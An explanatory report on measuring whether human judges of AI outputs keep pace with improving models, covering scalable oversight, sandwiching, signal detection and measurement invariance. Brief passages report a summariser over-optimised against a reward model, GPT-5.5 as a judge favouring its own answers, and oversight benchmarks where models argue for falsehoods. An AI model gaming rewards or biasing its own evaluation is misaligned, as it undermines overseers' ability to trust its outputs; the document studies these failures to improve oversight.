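# Measuring how human ability to evaluate AI outputs changes as models improve

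## Why the human judge has to be measured as well as the model

In human evaluation, people assess the quality of an AI system's outputs. The judge is the person who gives the verdict, and an item is one task together with the fixed output, or pair of outputs, that the judge evaluates. Developers train models on these verdicts, rank models by them and rely on them to catch mistakes. Models now improve from month to month, but whether people's ability to evaluate the outputs is keeping up is an open question. It is hard to study because a rise or fall in a score is not enough to answer it.

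### Where human verdicts enter

Most chat models learn partly from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The judges' consistent mistakes therefore become part of the training target. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) describes an early case in which researchers optimised a summarising model too hard against a reward model. The model produced repetitive and offensive summaries, and the researchers had to add a penalty for straying too far from human-written examples. Anyone could see that those summaries were bad, but judges get no such warning when a wrong output looks right to them.

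Verdicts also decide how models rank. On public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Professional work needs specialist judges. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that people without domain knowledge cannot reliably say whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Relying on specialists makes good verdicts slow and expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation ranked pieces of finished work without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If such verdicts are consistently biased, buyers pick the wrong model and developers work towards the wrong goal.

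People also review finished work before anyone uses it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, while the share of code changes labelled as AI-written rose from near zero to about 90%. The number of changes tripled but the pool of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that were reverted, or undone after being accepted, did not rise. He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts miss many defects.

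The evidence from open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans reviewed changes with traceable AI use less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. Among the contributors it calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

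These figures measure how often people look at the output, not how well they judge it. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read every line.

### Supervising a model that knows more than the judge

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Some researchers call it "amplified oversight", as in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the goal as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. This is hard to test experimentally because someone has to know the right answer to tell whether the supervision worked, and nobody knows it if the model is more capable than everyone.

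Cotra's way around this obstacle is called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group tries to get reliable work out of the model, using any tool, including the model itself, but no help from the experts, including anything they wrote earlier. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people who are fluent in only one of two languages have to train a model to translate between them, and fluent bilinguals set the standard. The experts supply the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict, known independently of the judge under test. If the non-experts fail, the researchers revise the method and repeat the cycle until they have one they could trust to work on the first attempt without experts to correct it. Bowman and colleagues ran a small, simplified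 version in 2022, with non-experts questioning an unreliable chat assistant.

A task can be used for sandwiching only until the model passes the experts, who can then no longer supply the ground truth. Non-experts also lose an advantage as models improve. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed, and found that the human judges probably owed part of the success to knowing things the models did not.

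### How far the models have come

Models already outperform specialists on many tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that people with biology PhDs average 40–50% on its private biology test and that the best models had far surpassed them. On HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test of clinical questions, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that the model won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons against professionals' own work. *EuroExec* (2026), however, found that frontier models still fall short of expert judgment on the decisions that European executives face.

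All of these tests measure the ability to do the work. Judging the work is a different task and often an easier one, since a person who could never have found a proof may still be able to follow it. Some outputs don't need a human judge. For example, GPT-5.5 helped find a proof about Ramsey numbers, a topic in combinatorics, and the proof-checking software Lean confirmed it. The human judge matters most for what Cotra calls fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice or summarising research, where no algorithm can judge the result.

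GDPval consists mostly of such tasks, and expert judges decide its wins by choosing the work they prefer. When a judge prefers the model's spreadsheet to the accountant's, the model's may be better, or it may contain an error that the judge missed. The win rate counts both cases as wins. So part of the evidence that models have overtaken professionals depends on how well professionals can tell which work is better, and knowing how well they can do this matters more as the win rate rises.

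Replacing human judges with AI does not remove the problem. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared clinical answers blind, and leading models then made the same comparisons. The AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the specialists' (a Kendall's tau of −0.2, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed peer reviews of scientific papers. Pairs of scientists reached a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.44 on whether a criticism was significant. Three AI judges agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.88, but with a human at only 0.43 to 0.55. The AI judges shared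 a standard that did not fully match the human one, so high agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right.

### Three things move at once

A single accuracy figure per year cannot show whether a change comes from the AI outputs, the judges or the way accuracy is measured. Suppose a team asks people every year to check a set of AI answers, and the share of correct verdicts falls from 73% one year to 50% the next. People may have got worse at judging, but a newer model also wrote the second set, and its mistakes may be harder to find. The judges may be different people, or the same people after another year of using AI every day. Experts may also have revised the answer key, or the team may have replaced the test.

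Changes to a test are easy to overlook when comparing scores. In April 2026 OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 35.4% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed the new model at 97.6% on the same tier, but in a version of the test labelled v2. The progress is surely real, but the difference between the two scores may also reflect changes to the test. When human judges are measured, the answer key can also be wrong. If a judge is right on 73% of yes-or-no items and the key is wrong on 10%, with errors independent of the judge's, the measured score is 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 27%, or about 68%. Answer keys probably become less accurate as models catch up with the experts who write them.

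It is also hard to keep the judges the same. *EuroExec* acknowledges that a different group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes less feasible over time as the organisation loses access to the experts who took part. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews and deals mainly with the models' side of the problem, warns that developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing.

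### Ability and difficulty on one scale

School examiners have long had a version of this problem, since a pupil who scores lower this year may simply have sat a harder paper. Psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities, deals with it by treating ability as latent: nobody observes it directly, and analysts infer it from many answers to many questions. The simplest model of this kind carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each judge an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct verdict is

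P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the judge succeeds half the time. Both are measured in logits, and each logit by which ability exceeds difficulty multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A judge with ability θ = 1 succeeds 73% of the time on items with difficulty b = 0. On items with b = 1, the same judge succeeds only 50% of the time, even though the judge's ability has not changed.

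| What happened between the two years | θ | b | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Items got harder, judge unchanged | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Judge got worse, items unchanged | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Judge improved as fast as items got harder | 2 | 1 | 73% |

The two middle rows have the same score for opposite reasons. The last row could also mislead, but differently, because a flat line on a chart would hide a large improvement in the judge.

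The formula uses only the difference θ − b between a judge's ability and an item's difficulty, so an analyst can add one logit to every ability and every difficulty without changing any predictions. If both the judges and the items are new in the second year, the analyst can compare judges within each year but not across years, and more data of the same kind would not help. Linking the two years' scales requires something that stays fixed, and the obvious choice is a set of items that judges see in both years.

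In the basic model, the success rate can also fall towards zero on very hard items. This suits tasks such as finding a planted flaw, an error that researchers have put into an output. But a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so analysts have to add a floor to the formula for that task.

### From votes to ratings

Many evaluations have no ground truth, only votes that one output is better than another. The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into scores with the same curve. Each AI model gets a strength s, and the probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))). An analyst chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use this curve on a different scale, where one logit equals 174 points. The classic Elo method updates ratings after every contest, moving more points from the loser to the winner when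 the win was less expected.

*WorkFactory* (2026) used an AI judge on GDPval tasks and rated WorkPilot-27B at 1612 and the smaller WorkPilot-4B at 1375. On the usual Elo scale, that 237-point gap means the larger model should win about 80% of their contests. The paper gives the larger model a 95% confidence interval of 1594 to 1631, calculated by repeatedly resampling the tasks. This interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not for bias in the judge, which would shift the ratings and could leave the interval just as narrow.

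The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the judge, so any change in how people vote changes the models' ratings. Suppose model A is one logit stronger than model B and wins 73% of the votes, a lead of 174 rating points. If one voter in five starts voting at random, A's share falls to about 68% and its lead to about 135 points. B would appear to be catching up on the leaderboard, although neither model had changed.

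## What evaluation ability is, and what keeping pace would mean

Evaluation ability is how well a judge separates good outputs from bad ones, regardless of how strict the judge is. A voter who starts choosing at random has lost the ability to tell two models apart, but a reviewer who starts demanding better work will approve fewer outputs without losing any ability. Researchers also use "evaluating AI" for at least five different judgments, and a person can be good at one and poor at another.

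### Five kinds of judgment

Spotting an error means looking at one output and saying whether it contains a mistake. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat reliable error detection as crucial to human oversight. They also count unfair outputs as errors, but point out that researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can score how well people detect unfairness.

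**Choosing the better of two outputs.** The judge compares the outputs with each other rather than with a fixed standard. Judges can still tend to favour whichever output comes first, which *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls position bias. A comparison also can't reveal that both outputs are bad. For example, a doctor who picks the less dangerous of two wrong diagnoses has still chosen correctly.

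Whether a judge calls an output acceptable depends on what the output is for and how strict the judge is. Linguists have the same difficulty when they ask people whether a sentence sounds acceptable. Some participants are reluctant to reject any sentence, a tendency that *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* calls a "yes" bias and measures separately from the ability to tell the sentences apart.

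**Telling AI work from human work** means judging who wrote something, not how good it is. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, measures how well interrogators identify the author of an answer separately from their tendency to pick one position. As models learn to write more like people, scores should drift towards chance. That would be weak evidence about error detection, since a lawyer who cannot tell who wrote a brief may still notice that it cites a case that does not exist.

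A judge is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is different from ability, because a judge who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Confidence can determine whether a person or an AI gets the final say. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) sent questions to people or to an AI model according to how confident each was. On the deception-detection tasks, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right, so it could not be used to decide when a person should take over.

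### Separating discrimination from the threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates a judge's ability from the judge's strictness. Each output leaves the judge with an impression of how faulty it looks. Bad outputs look faultier on average, but the impressions overlap, because some errors are subtle and some good work looks odd. The judge flags an output when the impression passes a cut-off. Let H be the share of bad outputs that the judge flags and F the share of good outputs that the judge flags by mistake. Then

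d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion below it. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the judge's discrimination, which is the distance between the judge's average impressions of good and bad outputs, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell good outputs from bad ones.

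The second measure, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means that the judge wants strong signs of a fault before flagging an output. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) follows convention in calling this "conservative", but for someone checking AI outputs it amounts to leniency, because an output does not have to look very good for the judge to accept it.

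Suppose a tracking study has two waves, or rounds of data collection, with these results:

| | First wave | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged (H) | 80% | 60% |
| Good outputs flagged (F) | 20% | 5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.68 | 1.90 |
| Cut-off (c) | 0 | 0.70 |
| Correct verdicts if half the outputs are bad | 80% | 77.5% |
| Correct verdicts if one output in ten is bad | 80% | 91.5% |

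The judges in the later wave catch fewer errors because they have become more lenient, even though their discrimination has risen. With a neutral cut-off and the same d′, they would catch about 83% of the bad outputs and wrongly flag 17% of the good ones. Changing their instructions might therefore help more than teaching them to recognise errors, which would miss the main problem. Similarly, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that factory quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their cut-off moves and not because they get worse at seeing faults.

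The last two rows show why the percentage of correct verdicts is a poor measure of ability. The same behaviour counts as a small decline or a large improvement depending on how many of the outputs are bad. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a practical case in 4,551 judgments by AI overseers on compliance tasks, where detailed accounts of how the work was done made some overseers reject correct work. Accuracy scores could not reveal that the cause was a shift in the overseers' cut-off, with no change in their discrimination.

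If its assumptions hold, d′ can also put studies that use single outputs and studies that use pairs on the same scale. A judge who sees one good and one bad output side by side should pick the good one with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a z value back into a proportion. That probability is 88% for the first wave and 91% for the later one.

Calculating d′ this way assumes that judges' impressions of good and bad outputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Equal spread is doubtful here because errors range from glaring to nearly invisible. If the impressions of bad outputs had about 1.37 times the spread of those of good outputs, judges whose ability had not changed could have produced the results in both waves just by moving their cut-off. The rise in d′ would then be an artefact, though it would still be wrong to conclude that the judges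 had got worse.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that testing the equal-spread assumption requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts. If judges rate each output on a scale from "certainly fine" to "certainly wrong", an analyst can treat each step of the scale as a possible cut-off and calculate H and F for it. Plotting these pairs gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination without assuming equal spread. Asking judges how sure they are is therefore useful even when researchers are not studying calibration.

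A smaller technical problem could also produce a false trend. A careful judge may flag no good outputs, which leaves d′ without a finite value because z(0) is minus infinity. One common remedy adds 0.5 to the number of flagged outputs and 1 to the total, for good and bad outputs alike. For a judge with no false flags, F is then 2.4% if the test has 20 good outputs and 0.25% if it has 200. For the same value of H, d′ is about 0.8 higher on the longer test. Researchers who lengthened their test between waves could mistake this difference for an improvement in the judges.

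### When errors become rare

Better models make fewer errors, and people judge differently when what they are looking for is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets such as weapons in luggage or abnormalities in medical images. When targets became rare, searchers demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one. Their cut-off, c, shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. In some experiments, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40%. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably in how far their cut-off moved.

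The size of the effect is uncertain, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may reflect selective publication. The shift was also larger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and people who check AI outputs seldom get such prompt feedback. Even so, if human judges work through a model's ordinary outputs, the share of errors they catch could fall every year simply because there are fewer errors to find. If researchers avoid this by making half the items bad, they will probably overestimate the share of errors the same people catch at work.

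### What deference does to a score

A judge can also score well by trusting the model. Suppose a judge knows the answer to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest. *Confirmation Bias* suggests that participants in earlier oversight experiments did something like this. If k is the share the judge knows and m is the model's accuracy, and if the two kinds of knowledge are independent, the judge's score is

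k + (1 − k)m

With a model that is 60% accurate, the judge scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72%. With a model that is 95% accurate, the judge scores 96.5%. The score rises by 24.5 points although the judge is no better at evaluating answers. The judge's improvement over accepting every answer falls from 12 points to 1.5.

Assuming independence makes even this too favourable to the judge, because people and models tend to find the same questions easy. If q is the share of the judge's known answers that the model also knows, the score is m + k(1 − q). Once the model knows everything the judge knows, q is 1 and the score is m. The judge's knowledge then adds nothing to the score, which is 95% if the model is 95% accurate.

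The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that the overlap is already large. The majority answer among their human participants was right on 49.9% of the test questions, while the AI model, GPT-5-mini, was wrong on 31.1%. If human and model errors had been independent, the majority would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of questions, but the actual figure was 8.9%. The participants were not experts, however, and specialists might know more things that the model does not.

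The extreme case is a judge who accepts every output. This judge's accuracy equals the model's, so in the same example it rises from 60% to 95%. By the usual convention, the judge's d′ stays at zero, because the judge flags no bad outputs and no good ones. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this arrangement OpenTrust. They point out that with a weak judge and a strong, mostly truthful model, OpenTrust would score better than any real method of oversight, even though it provides no oversight.

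Their alternative measure is how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. The model argues once for the true answer and once for a false one, and the researchers compare how strongly the judge believes it each time. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to the true answer when the model argues for it, and 0.6 to the false answer when the model argues for that instead, the difference in their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust the judge assigns 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero. One weakness, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method relies on today's models to imitate a dishonest model convincingly when asked.

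### Four meanings of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can mean at least four things, so the question of whether human judges are doing it can have several answers at once. Judges could keep the same ability on a fixed set of items, stay equally accurate on the outputs of current models, keep catching the same share of equally harmful errors, or keep improving on the model's answers by the same amount. The table applies all four meanings to judges who face a 60% accurate model in the first year and a 95% accurate one later. It assumes that all errors are equally harmful.

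| Judge | Errors caught in the first year's outputs, tested in both years | Accuracy on current outputs | Errors caught in current outputs | Gain over trusting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0%, then 0% | 60%, then 95% | 0%, then 0% | 0, then 0 points |
| Knows 30% of answers, independently of the model | 30%, then 30% | 72%, then 96.5% | 30%, then 30% | 12, then 1.5 points |
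| Knows 30% of answers, all of which the later model knows too | 30%, then 30% | 72%, then 95% | 30%, then 0% | 12, then 0 points |

**Constant ability on fixed items.** Researchers give judges the same outputs in every wave and check whether d′ stays the same. This is the most direct way to find out whether people themselves are changing, for instance whether years of relying on AI have made them worse at checking it. But it is too easy a target for oversight research. The judge in the bottom row meets this target perfectly and catches none of the current model's errors. People could remain excellent at noticing a 2023 chatbot's invented references while missing a 2026 model's errors.

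**Constant accuracy on current outputs.** This is attractive because it concerns the systems people actually use. In its simple form, though, it is the most misleading of the four, because even the judge who accepts everything appears to improve as bad outputs become rarer. Researchers can fix this by using equal numbers of good and bad outputs in each wave and reporting d′. The judge who accepts everything would then be right 50% of the time in every wave. But researchers have to find enough bad outputs from a model that seldom produces them, and be certain that those outputs are bad.

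The repaired version is demanding, because judges have to improve as fast as the errors get harder to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight in four games and found that its success rate fell in all of them as the supervised system grew stronger. The games pitted AI models against each other, so they don't show how fast human judges would fall behind. But they do suggest that accuracy won't stay constant unless oversight methods improve too.

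**Constant detection of errors of equal harm.** A reviewer who misses more clumsy sentences but catches the same share of dangerous drug doses has kept pace by this standard. It comes closest to the purpose of oversight and is probably the best target of the four. It needs a limit on false alarms, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. It also needs a scale of harm that stays consistent from year to year, but new models may make kinds of harmful errors that older ones could not.

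There are also few serious errors, so the measurements are imprecise. If judges catch 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%. Researchers can add cases by planting flaws, provided the flaws resemble the errors models make.

Total harm can change even if reviewers catch a constant share of bad outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while the number of applications triples, so harmful approvals rise by half. The number of code changes tripled at the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10% are bad, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones. They miss 20. If a better model produces 3,000 outputs, of which 5% are bad, and reviewers catch 60% of the bad ones, they miss 60. Keeping total harm constant therefore requires tracking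 the volume of outputs and the model's error rate, as well as the share of bad outputs that reviewers catch.

**Constant gain over simply trusting the model.** This compares the final decisions with what would have happened if everyone had accepted the model's answers. It exposes empty deference at once, and *Confirmation Bias* recommends simple deference as a baseline for tests of oversight. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy of a person who takes AI advice. Subtracting the model's own accuracy from it leaves

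gain = h(1 − m)(1 − w) − (1 − h)m(1 − r)

where h is the person's accuracy without help, m is the model's accuracy, and w and r are the shares of wrong and right advice that the person follows after initially disagreeing. The first term counts the model's errors that the person avoids, and the second counts the right answers that the person throws away. The formula assumes that the person and the model err independently and that nobody abandons an answer the model agrees with.

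The gain can easily be negative. Berger and colleagues analysed ten sets of decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. On average, the model disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and people then accepted its advice only 34% of the time. It disagreed and was wrong in 13% of cases, and people then kept their own answers 80% of the time. By these averages, people rejected wrong advice in about 10% of all cases and correct advice in about 14%, so they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who had advice from a 90% accurate lie-detection model were only 76% accurate.

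It is nevertheless wrong to demand a constant gain from judges as models improve, because the gain in the formula can never exceed h(1 − m). A person who is right half the time can add at most 2.5 points to a 95% accurate model. Differences this small are also hard to measure. Xu and colleagues found a gain of 0.4 points from combining people with AI on 952 questions, and estimated that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

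An average gain also gives every error the same weight. A judge who lowers the average by questioning correct answers might still be worth having if their questioning occasionally prevents a disaster. If a model misled people only rarely, when the stakes were high, a judge's gain on ordinary questions would be almost no evidence of whether they would notice.

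## Measurement invariance: when a score means the same thing at two dates

All four ways of keeping pace compare scores from two dates, which is valid only if the score measures the same thing both times. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, uses a probabilistic definition, under which people with the same level of the underlying quality must have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to. In a tracking study, the groups are the waves. A judge who takes the test in 2026 and an equally able judge who takes it in 2030 should have the same chance of getting any particular score. The waves can still differ in average ability, which is the difference the study is meant to detect.

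### The factor model

Most tests of invariance use factor analysis, which explains why several scores rise and fall together by assuming that they all reflect a latent quality, called a factor. The model for each score is

x = τ + λξ + ε

Here x is the observed score, such as an answer's rating for fluency or a judge's mark on one part of a test. The factor, ξ (xi), is the answer's quality or the judge's ability. The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected score when ξ is zero, and the loading, λ (lambda), is how many points the expected score rises when ξ rises by one unit. The residual, ε (epsilon), is the rest of the score, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with the factor. Wicherts and Dolan (2010) explain in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* that it includes both random error and anything that affects this score but not the others, such as a judge's skill at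 noticing invented references.

A change in τ corresponds to a change in an item's difficulty, b, in the Rasch model. A change in λ has no counterpart there, because the Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong judges from weak ones equally well.

### A rubric whose total changes meaning

Suppose judges rate a model's answers from 0 to 10 for fluency, confidence, citations and correctness, and researchers add up the four ratings. The factor is the answer's quality. Zero is the average quality of the first year's answers, and one unit is their standard deviation. The first year's model is weak, and the answers it gets wrong also tend to be clumsy and hesitant. The later model writes everything fluently and confidently, including its mistakes. With invented numbers, the ratings might behave like this:

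| | τ, first year | λ, first year | τ, later | λ, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 6 | 1.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Confidence | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Citations | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Correctness | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 27 | 3.5 |

An excellent answer, two units above zero, gets 34 points in both years. A poor answer, two units below zero, gets 10 points in the first year and 20 in the later one, although its ratings for citations and correctness are as bad as before. Even if the later model's answers were no better on average, the average total would rise from 22 to 27, which would look like progress.

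The judges may be rating fluency by exactly the same standard as in the first year, when it was a useful clue to whether an answer was right. In the later year, fluency is no longer a clue to correctness, but it still counts for a quarter of the available points.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the one before. *Configural* invariance requires the same number of factors at both dates, with the same scores loading on each. Meredith adds that corresponding loadings should have the same sign. With configural invariance alone, researchers can say that the ratings have the same general structure, but they can't compare any scores. The rubric fails even this test, because fluency and confidence no longer load on the quality factor at all. It would have passed if their loadings had only dropped to 0.3.

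*Metric* invariance, also called weak invariance, requires equal loadings. According to *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports*, researchers need it to compare correlations between factors. For example, they could test whether people who judge code well also judge prose well, and whether that link is as strong as it was four years earlier. When loadings differ, the bias depends on the level of quality, as with the rubric's ten extra points for poor answers and none for excellent ones.

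*Scalar*, or strong, invariance also requires equal intercepts, and it allows averages to be compared. If the average quality of answers rises by half a unit and the first year's loadings still hold, scores should rise in proportion to those loadings, with fluency up by 0.75 points, confidence by 0.5, citations by 0.75 and correctness by 1. If fluency rises by 3 points instead, quality can explain only 0.75 of them, so the intercept for fluency must have risen by 2.25.

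A study of trends in average ability needs this level of invariance, but researchers often don't test for it. Wicherts and Dolan describe a survey of 110 invariance studies published in 2005, of which only 27 tested the intercepts. Researchers concluded that invariance held in 69 of the studies, but only 16 of those could rule out a difference in intercepts. Leaving out the intercepts can hide bias. One team found equal loadings on a Dutch children's intelligence test and concluded that it had little bias against children from immigrant families, but Wicherts and Dolan found severe bias when they reanalysed the study with the intercepts included.

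*Strict* invariance also requires equal residual variances, so that scores are equally noisy at both dates. Researchers can then compare individual scores directly. Suppose a company hires judges who score at least 70 on a test, and a candidate's ability gives an expected score of 65. If the residual has a standard deviation of 5 points, the candidate has a 16% chance of passing. If the standard deviation is 10, the same candidate has a 31% chance.

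### Testing invariance across waves

To test for invariance, an analyst fits a series of nested models, each forcing more parameters to be equal across waves. The first has the same structure in both waves but lets the parameter values differ. The second forces the loadings to be equal, the third also the intercepts, and the fourth also the residual variances. Each constraint makes the fit somewhat worse, and the analyst checks whether it worsens by more than chance would explain. If the same judges take the test in both waves, the analyst also has to let the residuals for each part of the test correlate across waves, because a judge who is unusually good at checking references in 2026 probably still will be in 2030.

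The traditional measure of misfit is chi-square (χ²). With enough judges, it will reject invariance because of differences too small to matter. Many researchers therefore use the comparative fit index, or CFI, which compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline model in which the scores are all unrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The df are degrees of freedom, which increase as the model has fewer free parameters, and the zeros mark the baseline model. A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit. Researchers usually credit Cheung and Rensvold's 2002 paper with the rule that invariance is acceptable if a new set of constraints lowers the CFI by no more than 0.01. Here is an invented case in which two groups of judges take a four-part test in different years and the baseline model has a χ² of 1,012 with 12 degrees of freedom:

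| Model | χ² | df | CFI | Change in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure | 10 | 4 | 0.994 | |
| Equal loadings | 16 | 7 | 0.991 | −0.003 |
| Equal loadings and intercepts | 40 | 10 | 0.970 | −0.021 |

The loadings pass and the intercepts fail, so the analyst can compare correlations across the two years but not averages. The χ² test gives the same result here. But with ten times as many judges and the same slight differences in loadings, χ² would rise by about 33 at the second step instead of 6, and the test would reject equal loadings, even though the change in CFI would still be about −0.003.

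*The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being* compares older adults in China and France and reports CFI changes of 0.001 and 0.002, far inside the limit. In *Personal Recovery in the General Population*, the CFI fell by 0.011 when the researchers tested scalar invariance. They accepted scalar invariance anyway, because two other indices looked good and the drop was only just over the limit. That may well have been sensible, but a cut-off offers little protection if researchers waive it in close cases.

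Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, reviewed how psychologists test for measurement invariance. Studies that reported fit indices such as the CFI tended to claim higher levels of invariance. These indices may reject invariance less often than χ², or researchers may prefer to report whichever measure supports their scale.

Hayduk (2016) raises a more basic objection in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, arguing that researchers habitually neglect to test the configural model properly before they build on it. The later steps only show whether each constraint makes the fit much worse, so a small change in CFI doesn't rule out an error in the configural model, such as treating two abilities as one.

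The CFI also measures the fit of the whole model, not the size of any bias. In a test with many parts, one part can shift by several points without lowering the CFI by 0.01. A tracking study should therefore report the estimated bias in points next to the fit index, so readers can compare it with the trend. A bias of half a point hardly matters if judges' scores have risen by ten points, but it could account for half the change if they have risen by one.

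### Partial invariance

A test can be useful even if only some of its parts are invariant. Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén argued for partial invariance in 1989, and Putnick and Bornstein found it reported for about a third of the tests they reviewed. The analyst lets the parameters that changed take different values at each date and keeps the others equal. According to Wicherts and Dolan, if enough unbiased scores remain, this gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in averages and shows how large the bias is.

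With the rubric, the analyst would let the intercepts and loadings for fluency and confidence differ between the two years, and compare the years through citations and correctness. The estimated average quality would then be the same in both years. The total out of 40 would still show five points of false progress, because partial invariance corrects the estimate of the factor but not the sum of the ratings.

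Researchers can look for the scores that have changed by using modification indices, which estimate how much dropping a single constraint would improve the model's fit. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) lists this method along with two newer ones, alignment, which is designed for comparing many groups, and direct comparison of the parameters. Analysts who test enough constraints will find some that look wrong by chance, so it's better to name the constraints they suspect before seeing the data.

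Even a perfect search can't always identify what changed. Suppose the rubric's loadings had stayed the same, and between the two years the average rating had risen by 3 points for fluency and 2 for confidence but not at all for citations or correctness. Quality may have stayed the same while the ratings for fluency and confidence drifted upwards. Or quality may have risen by two units, which would explain both increases exactly, while judges became stricter about citations and correctness by 3 and 4 points, just enough to cancel the improvement. Both explanations fit the ratings equally well. If judges instead became more lenient on all four ratings in proportion to the loadings, estimated quality would rise and no failure of invariance would be detected. As with the Rasch scale, telling these cases apart requires something fixed, such as ground truth or unchanged answers.

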